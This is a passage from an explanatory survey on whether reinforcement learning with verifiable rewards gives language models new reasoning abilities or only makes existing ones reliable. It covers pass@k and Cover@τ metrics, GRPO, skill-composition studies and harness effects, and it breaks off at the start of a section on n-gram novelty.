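Practice on thousands of similar games might teach a model something new, or it might make the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. The same question arises in mathematics and programming, where developers also rely heavily on practice. To find out which has happened, researchers give the base model many attempts at the same tasks.

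### How a model learns from checked answers

The usual form of practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs tasks that a program can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem without being shown how to solve it, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model to make right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

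A common version, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model would have to learn from such problems to go beyond what it can already do.

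Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model gives a right answer with probability *Q*, the ideal trained model gives one with probability

*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

where *a* is larger when the penalty is weaker. With *a* = 100, a success rate of 1% becomes 50%, but a rate of one in 100,000 only becomes one in 1,000, and zero stays zero.

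The theorem treats each problem separately, though. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on one can make it better at another that it almost never solved. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers look for rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

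pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

To estimate pass@k, researchers could make *k* attempts at each problem and see whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. The standard method is to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the right ones, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that include at least one right answer:

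pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula would give 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve is often the least certain.

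Luck also raises pass@k. Someone who guesses blindly among five options is right 20% of the time, and has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 16 guesses. A high pass@k can therefore come from a latent ability, one that the model has but rarely shows, or merely from lucky guesses. The risk of lucky guesses depends on the task. It is nearly impossible to write a program that passes a good set of tests by accident, but answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

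### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started with open Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already received some instruction training. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem and gave the base models no worked examples, which if anything put them at a disadvantage.

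The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number grew. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 olympiad-level problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

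Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but after 450 steps the model solved fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. On Minerva, another maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed its trained version by about 9% when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those.

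To check for lucky guesses, the researchers removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. They then read the solutions that led to right answers on the hardest remaining problems. The base model found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. On the hardest questions in GSM8K, it found a sound solution to 24 of 25. These samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base model's rare successes.

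The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the base model's own more likely outputs. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't give it new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

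The evidence that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is less consistent than the evidence that it fails to expand that set. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and the pass@256 scores on Omni-MATH ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model. The table shows a clear drop only with longer training.

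### How training can lose a rare solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for that drop. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 92.3% of the time, and the problem then has no direct effect on training. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model's parameters, and the rare solution may disappear before it has been rewarded often enough.

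Zhou tested this by changing how the model was trained on such problems. If the base model failed a problem in all eight attempts, the training ignored the rewards for that problem and instead penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers. Across three training runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method scored higher than ordinary GRPO, both with one attempt per problem and with many. That fits the explanation, though other models might behave differently.

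The method can only preserve what the base model could already do. Zhou says explicitly that it doesn't discover solutions the base model lacks.

### Evidence that training can go further

Other researchers have reported gains even at large *k*. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes the company's earlier method, ProRL (2025), which continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. NVIDIA says the extra steps expanded the range of problems models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall. Longer training can't fully explain the gains, because pass@256 fell steadily in the run by Yue and colleagues.

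Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, summarise ProRL as finding strategies that base models didn't reach even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where base models did badly at first. Their own results suggest the same. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables, and predicting what a piece of code will do.

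On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up with its trained version in the range tested. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model may find new solutions more easily during training. But Yue and colleagues had tested another trained version of the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same competition, and the base model eventually overtook it. The two trained models had learned from different data, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

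The two teams also used different sampling settings, which affect pass@k. A higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random, and a higher top-p lets it consider less likely words. Cheng and colleagues found that raising either setting improved the trained model's pass@k at large *k*, because training had made its answers less varied. Yue and colleagues found that a higher temperature helped the trained model a little but didn't close the gap. Anyone comparing two pass@k curves should check that each model was sampled with settings that suit it.

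The clearest gains came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. At both sizes, the trained model solved puzzles that the base model didn't solve in the same number of attempts. Training on other subjects didn't have this effect. Models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, scored at most 1.2% on the puzzles, while the two models trained on all six domains scored 39% and 45%.

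Cheng and colleagues suspect that zebra puzzles are rare in pretraining data and that reinforcement learning therefore had to teach the skill rather than bring it out. That seems plausible, but they can't check it without Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the pretraining data themselves. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as right only if every intermediate step was right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

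| Operations in the test problem | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of training on problems with 11 to 14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | Better pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 |

The last row is the best evidence in this debate that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The base model almost never solved these problems, and neither its pretraining nor its later practice included any problem that long. But the gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or far too hard.

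Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training takes a model beyond what its base model can do only if pretraining left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The second condition follows from how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong.

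How well the pretraining data covers a task also explains much of the disagreement. Web text contains a lot of mathematics and code, so base models can already solve most standard problems given enough attempts, and reinforcement learning mainly makes them succeed more often. Models have more left to learn from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks like zebra puzzles.

The explanation fits some results less well than others. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model failed 31% of the Omni-MATH problems even in 256 attempts, so there was still room for improvement. Perhaps too few of the practice problems were at the edge of its competence, or eight attempts per problem were too few to find the rare solutions. Raising the number of attempts in training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still solved more problems than the trained model when both were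 given enough attempts.

Cai and colleagues applied the idea of an edge to ordinary models. They took five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used 256 attempts per problem to find each model's edge, and chose practice problems accordingly. Standard reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while their method raised it by 9.8 points.

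However, in each of three rounds, the model trained on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge before practising by itself, so the gain may come partly from distillation. Twenty solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, but the researchers asked the teacher to show useful habits, such as checking its work and trying several approaches. These habits might have helped the model use mathematics it already knew. If so, the worked solutions were closer to elicitation than to teaching, and even a large rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that training created the underlying knowledge.

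The experiments with generated problems also show that reinforcement learning depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on long problems in one story setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many short problems the models saw in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the models to solve long problems in that setting. When it made up 1%, the models could learn to solve them, even those with 20 operations.

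### Does one success in a thousand count?

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is too unreliable to count as having the capability, but its rare successes may still matter.

Whether a model's rare success before further training shows that the ability was already there depends first on how likely that success was by chance. Blind guessing would find the right whole number below 1,000 about once in a thousand attempts, so a model that does the same is no better than chance. But guessing would almost never produce a working fifty-line program, so a model that writes one even once in a thousand attempts must already have most of what it needs.

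It also depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. With an automatic check, a user can keep sampling until something works, and 5,000 attempts would produce at least one right answer 99% of the time. The model and the check together are reliable, even though the model alone isn't. This is a concern in cybersecurity, where an attacker can test each attempt on a private copy of the target software. Without a check, a user would have to pick out one right answer from among 999 wrong ones.

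Rare successes may also be less useful for further training than common ones. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) trained models on problems that the models had failed at first but solved within eight more attempts. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's single-attempt score on a logical reasoning test from 50.3% to 62.6%. The gain came from problems solved within the first few extra attempts, and those that took longer added nothing overall. The test was multiple-choice, so some of the late successes were probably lucky guesses based on poor reasoning.

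Liu and colleagues treat "solved within *k* attempts" as an observation from a limited number of attempts, not as a label for what a model can do. The same applies to failures. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

### Replacements for pass@k

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, argue that pass@k at large *k* is too weak a measure of reasoning, because it approaches 100% for any problem that a model has some chance of getting right. They show this with probability problems from OMEGA, a set of generated maths tasks. The test set has only 30 distinct answers, and the model "solved" every problem within 8,192 attempts before any further training.

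Cover@τ, a proposed replacement for pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, while another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With more attempts, the first model's pass@k rises towards 100%, while the second's stays at 50%. But with τ set at 80%, the first model's Cover@τ is zero and the second's is 50%.

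Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all possible thresholds. For *k* = 128, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%, so the measure depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds and very little on how often it does.

Dragoi and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions they had trained by reinforcement learning. These are averages over five OMEGA tasks, using problems that differed from the training problems:

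| Model | pass@1 | Right at least 20% of the time | Right at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

KL-Cov is a method that discourages a model from settling on a few kinds of answer too early. By this measure, both trained models clearly beat the original, with the largest relative gain in problems they solve reliably.

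Other proposals tighten pass@k. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the answer are right. This deals with guessing directly, but a person or a program has to judge the reasoning. Maj@k counts a problem as solved if most of the attempts are right. G-Pass@k requires a chosen share of the *k* attempts to be right.

Reliability measures like Cover@τ are better than pass@k for deciding what a model can be trusted to do, but they can't show whether training created an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 90%, the problem passes an 80% threshold even though the model could already solve it sometimes. Pass@k is still better for telling whether the ability is new, provided that the answers are hard to guess and someone reads a sample of the solutions.

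Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "new" means. When reinforcement learning makes a rare success dependable, the trained model has a capability that its base model lacked, but the underlying ability was already there. The experiments on zebra puzzles and long arithmetic problems are stronger evidence that training can create an ability, because the trained models solved problems that their base models rarely or never solved.

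### Do the findings apply to the largest models?

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, most have 7 or 8 billion, and the best-controlled experiment used models with only 100 million. These experiments therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning only sharpened what the base models behind GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could already do.

Some of the reasoning should carry over. A model of any size gets no reward signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. But a stronger base model will fail every attempt on fewer problems, so it can learn from more of them. A developer with more computing power can also have the model attempt each problem more times. Yue and colleagues suggest that much longer training, and tasks in which the model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might take models past the limit they observed. Developers of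 frontier models are likely to use both.

Outsiders usually can't settle this because they can't access the base models of the leading commercial systems, but the developers could run the comparison themselves. OpenAI, for example, could give Astra's base model several hundred attempts, with the same tools, at the FrontierMath problem that Astra was the first to solve. One sound solution would show that the ability was already there. Failure would be less conclusive, because 256 failures in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1.2%.

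## When does a combination of old skills count as a new one?

A model may combine familiar skills to solve a problem that no earlier model could solve. An older model may, for example, be good at every step of a sum in French but still fail to put the steps together. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether a success shows a new ability to combine skills or just better performance on the separate steps.

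### The counting argument

The number of possible skill combinations is one reason to think that models combine skills in new ways rather than repeat combinations from their training text. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000. A corpus of 50 billion sentences, each showing a different set of five, would cover less than 1% of them. So a model that succeeds on randomly chosen sets must be handling many that it never saw in training.

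*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) builds on this idea. It treats language as a collection of short texts, each requiring *k* randomly chosen skills to understand. A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair is the share for texts that need both. The paper also assumes that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its excess loss, the part of its prediction error that doesn't come from language being unpredictable.

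The proof works by joining texts together. If the larger model makes half as many errors per text as the smaller one, it makes as many errors on two joined texts as the smaller model makes on one. The joined text needs 2*k* skills, which can be regrouped as *k* random pairs. The theory's guarantees about single skills in the smaller model therefore apply to pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends them to sets of four.

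The theory assumes that each text's skills are drawn at random, but in real writing algebra appears with geometry far more often than with sewing. It also assumes that mistakes on comprehension questions closely track the excess loss. The theory doesn't define what it means to combine two skills. In a joined text, one skill may belong to the first half and the other to the second, so a model could use both without connecting them.

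### Testing random sets of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument into a test. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each random combination of *k* skills and a topic, a model must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that show all the skills. A second model grades the answers. The model gets three tries at each combination, and its score is the share of combinations for which at least one answer got full marks.

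| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict version | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | – |

The strict version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name.

With the remaining 84 skills there are only about 31 million sets of five, not trillions, so the argument depends on how rare the skills are. From an open collection of training text, Yu and colleagues estimated that the average skill has a frequency of at most 1.44% and the average topic at most 0.22%, in a corpus of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of times that a given set of five appears with a given topic is at most

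0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

So training covers at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4's success rate is 12%, so even if it succeeded on every combination covered in training, over a third of its successes would be new combinations. With six skills, coverage falls to 0.1% and the success rate is 8%, so nearly all the successes would be new.

The margin for five skills is small. If five skills occur together twice as often as independence predicts, training could cover 14% of the combinations, which is more than GPT-4 got right. The researchers checked independence only for pairs, and GPT-4's training data are secret and may be larger than the collection they used. The margin for six skills is much larger, but the result comes from few answers. The 8% probably represents two or three successes, because only about a third of the original 100 sets would contain no common skill.

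With so few successes, the grader's reliability matters a lot. GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2-70B full marks on 28% of pairs of skills, while LLaMA-2-70B gave itself full marks on 90%. Human grading didn't resolve this, because the grades of five language researchers differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's. GPT-4's own score on sets of five skills fell from 36% to 24% when the only change was to withhold credit for skills it had named.

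The skills also have to be separable, and the researchers had already removed those that were hard to combine with others. Skill-Mix is therefore decent evidence that a 2023 model could use easily combined skills in combinations it hadn't seen, but it can't show how well models combine skills in general.

### What the separate steps predict

Evaluators judging a score on a combined task should first calculate the score they would expect from the model's accuracy on each step. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it should get both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. A score of 80% on the combined task then needs no further explanation.

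Errors are often not independent. The model will get both steps right 90% of the time if it fails them on the same problems, and 80% of the time if it never fails both on the same problem. Any score from 80% to 90% is therefore consistent with its scores on the separate steps. A score of 35% is too low, so something must go wrong when the model joins them. It may not notice that a second step is needed, or it may lose the result of the first. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), which tested models with worked examples in the prompt, found that recognising the combination and matching each skill to the right step were crucial.

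Here are two invented cases in which the score on a pair rises from 35% to 80%:

| | Each step alone | Predicted for both | Actual score on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, older model | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| Case A, newer model | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Case B, older model | 60% | 36% | 35% |
| Case B, newer model | 90% | 81% | 80% |

In case A, the newer model has learned to join the steps. In case B, the older model could already join them, and the newer one has only become more reliable at each step. The last column alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to test the steps separately on both models.

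### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

To study how models learn to combine skills, researchers need to control which skills and combinations a model has already seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with made-up functions that change strings of letters. Suppose *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter. Then *f*(cat) is "tac" and *g*(*f*(cat)) is "ttaacc". The model learned the functions separately, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning.

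Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can gain new skills in this way. Their most interesting evidence is that reinforcement learning on compositions in one task helped a model compose in a second task where it had no such training, provided it already knew the second task's basic skills. This suggests the model learned something general about joining steps, not just a list of combinations. They didn't see this transfer when they trained models on the same data by next-token prediction, the ordinary supervised method.

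Practice on short chains can also help with longer ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) took 24 string functions from the study by Yuan's team and added ten ways of passing results between them. Reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy at several depths of nesting, on combinations that were absent from all the training. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of ordinary problems so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After training on linked pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. But training on linked pairs also improved scores on standard tests, so some of the gain may have come from doing each step better, as in case B.

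In other experiments, practice alone wasn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the earlier supervised training included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't help, even though the model already had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan's team.

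*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests how both results could be right. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3%. Training first on supervised examples of composition raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as the direct method. Practice at combining skills probably doesn't help a model that almost never combines them correctly by chance, and Yuan's team may have started with a model that sometimes did.

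Training a model on skills separately doesn't seem to be a good substitute for training it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills might not be enough for combined tasks. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on each skill without giving it the ability to combine them.

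### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, compared combination with two other ways of going beyond the training problems. They based the three on Boden's kinds of creativity and generated matching mathematics problems for each:

- **Exploratory** problems apply a practised method to a harder case. A model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then has to do the same for a twelve-sided figure.
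- **Compositional** problems join two skills that the model practised separately. It learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative** problems need a different strategy. The model practises solving cubic equations by trying fractions, then gets *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0, which no fraction solves. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*¹⁰ − 4*t*⁵ − 32 = 0, a quadratic in *t*⁵.

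The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Its gains on exploratory problems varied by subject. Accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on harder zebra puzzles but by only 8 on harder geometry problems. After training on problems up to level 4, the model solved 3% of level 5 greatest common divisor problems.

Training improved accuracy much less on compositional problems. The trained model often scored above 69% on each separate skill, yet it showed little or no gain on most problems that combined them. If the steps were independent and only had to be done in sequence, a model with 69% accuracy on each of two skills would solve about 48% of the combined problems. But Sun and colleagues designed the problems to require integrating the skills, and the model may lack the ability to work out how they fit together.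 Weak component skills could also explain some of the failures. Accuracy on pattern matching rose from 6% to only 22%, so the model would usually fail problems that depend on it, however good its other skills were.

On transformative problems, accuracy after training was often 0%. The largest gain was 10 percentage points, and the model's written reasoning showed it was still using the old method on variants where that method happened to work. In a test on the rank of matrices, the original model got 70% on the transformative version, and training with the conventional method lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

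These problems need a strategy that people already know but that the model's practice problems don't use. The substitution for the fifth-degree equation is a known trick, so a model that used it might be remembering it. The failures also come from a small, old model, so they are weak evidence about what frontier models can do.

Sun led a second study, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which found much better results for combining skills. It used a set of programming problems called DELTA. The researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs that predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The model practised six kinds of scene separately, including rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and several balls at once. The researchers then gave it scenes that combined two of these.

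| Type of problem | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Practised kinds, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard level | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new dynamics | near 0% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast with OMEGA to two kinds of combination. Programs combine "structurally", because a model can merge a piece of code for gravity with one for a moving container. The mathematics problems need "strategic" combination, in which the model has to invent new reasoning steps. This is plausible, since programmers design code modules to fit together. But the two studies also used different base models and amounts of training data, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

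The figure of 60 to 70% is also roughly what we would expect from the separate skills. Two independent skills at 70% would give 49% for the pair, and two at 85% would give 72%. The model could evidently combine the skills with little or no loss in performance. It had almost never solved such scenes before training, but it had rarely solved the single-skill ones either. The result therefore looks more like case B than case A, with most of the improvement coming from the separate skills.

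The failures on new dynamics are harder to interpret. In one example, a ball starts in a special position and bounces straight up and down forever. Sun and colleagues believe that such cases require the model to discover new invariants, properties that stay the same throughout the motion. But a fully correct simulator should handle these cases without any new idea, so the model's programs may just have had errors that only unusual starting conditions exposed.

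### Is it combination or just length?

Most of these experiments make a combination harder by making it longer. A model that can apply two functions in a row may manage five by repeating the same routine, and it's doubtful that this shows a new way of combining them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticise Yuan's team and others for treating composition as chaining, and use a number puzzle called Countdown to separate the two.

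In the puzzle, a model has to reach a target by using each of several given numbers once, with any of the four arithmetic operations. For example, it can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, which here is *A* × *B* × *C* + *D*. Park and colleagues used larger puzzles to test length, and unseen patterns in puzzles of the same size to test combination.

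Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six, so they could handle greater length to some extent. But the smallest model produced most of the five-number patterns long before it could use them reliably.

The combination test used training puzzles without the pattern *A*/*B* + *C* or any four-number pattern built from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, the three-number one first and the longer ones later, which suggests that it was building them from smaller pieces. The base model could already write the patterns but almost never used them on the puzzles that needed them. Training mostly taught the model when a pattern applies, which is similar to recognising that a task needs two skills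 together.

The arrangement of the steps mattered as well as their number. The numbers 8, 8, 3 and 3 make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3). A model writing this from left to right has to choose the first division before it writes the complicated part in brackets, which Park and colleagues call a "lookahead bottleneck". When the smallest model used four-number patterns whose main operation was division, it was right 88% of the time if the two sides were equally complex, 77% if the complicated part came first and 61% if it came last.

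In the 7-billion-parameter model, the last two figures were 83% and 80%, and for subtraction the second was slightly higher than the first. The bottleneck may therefore matter much less for large models. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a combination only by how many skills it contains. An evaluator who tests only easy arrangements could conclude that a model combines four skills reliably, even though it fails when the same four come in another order.

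### Harnesses that make combination easier

A harness can also make it easier for a model to combine skills by reducing how much it has to handle at once. In an ordinary harness, a model working on a long task reads a growing record of everything it has done, which may look unlike anything it saw in training. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps long texts outside the prompt. The main model writes a short program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call, and puts the answers together. Every call then gets a short, familiar task even when the whole task is new.

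They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, scores on the long tasks closely tracked scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks, but less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. The harness also helped training transfer between subjects. A model trained to find texts in similar writing styles got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because the same way of dividing the work suited both.

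Separate model calls mattered most when each piece of text needed judgement. A harness that could only run code did well on tasks that a program could solve, such as tracing a route through a network, but did poorly when a task required understanding many passages.

As with ARC-AGI-3, evaluators need to keep the harness fixed to credit a gain to the model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on easier, artificial tasks with fake sub-calls, then compared it with the original in the same harness. The trained model did 26.9% better on average on a set of difficult long-text benchmarks. Both models had the same tools, so some of that gain must come from the training.

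### Criteria for a new skill

A combination can reasonably be counted as a new skill if it works on pairings that were absent from training, transfers to other material, succeeds more often than the success rates of its parts predict, and can be reused as part of something larger.

Success on unseen pairings rules out simple recall but doesn't prove that a skill is new. The bouncing-ball model met this criterion, yet improvement in its separate skills can explain most of the result. The pairings should also come from a random draw or a list fixed in advance, because a developer who tries hundreds of combinations can find a few that work.

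Transfer to other tasks is stronger evidence, because a model could learn one kind of combination as a fixed routine. If practice at combining string functions helps a model combine steps in a different task, what it learned can't be specific to strings. For the sum in French, evaluators could check whether the model also does better at subtraction in French or addition in Polish, provided it already knew the number words. If only addition in French improved, the developer may have trained the model on it directly.

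To apply the third criterion, evaluators should compare how far each model's combined score falls short of the score its parts predict. In case A, the older model fell short by 46 percentage points and the newer one by 1. Each step was as reliable in the older model, so the parts don't predict this improvement, and the newer model has clearly learned to join them. This isn't evident from its score alone, which almost matches the prediction. In case B, both models fell short by 1 point. A combined score can also exceed the prediction if one step provides clues to the other, so evaluators should measure the steps under conditions as close as possible to the combined task.

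Reuse is the most demanding criterion, and it relates to Arthur's point that some technologies become building blocks for others. A second experiment with DELTA shows how to test it. Its tasks came from Manufactoria, a puzzle game where players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers rewrote the game in their own programming language, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions in that form.

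One family of puzzles required a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The model solved none of these, even with 128 attempts at each. It eventually mastered them after practising basic puzzles and then puzzles about matching more complicated colour patterns. When the second stage instead used puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary numbers, the model made little progress. The pattern-matching skill therefore transferred only to a task with a similar structure.

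The model also mastered the family without this preparation. The researchers first gave it partial credit for each test case that its factory passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts passed every test, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that training can take a model from no observed successes to mastery. On a harder family, though, partial credit never produced a complete solution.

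Zhang and colleagues report another kind of reuse, in which their harness calls an entire learned solver as one step in a larger task. One reliable call then replaces many separate steps. But errors accumulate over repeated calls, as they do over the tokens of a long answer, so a skill reliable enough to use alone may need to become much more reliable before other skills can build on it.

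## How is the novelty of an output scored?

Unlike most of the tests so far, writing a poem, a story or a research idea has no right answer, so evaluators who want to measure novelty have to score the output itself. They can compare its wording or meaning with earlier text, count how many different answers the model gives, or ask a judge to rate it.

A high novelty score doesn't show that a model has a new ability, because the model can use an existing skill to write a sentence that nobody has written before.

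### Counting new runs of words

Searches for leaked test questions look for n-grams, or runs of *n* words, that a test shares with the training data. The n-gram novelty of a text is the reverse, the share of its n-grams that are missing from a reference collection, usually the model's training data. Take this sentence:

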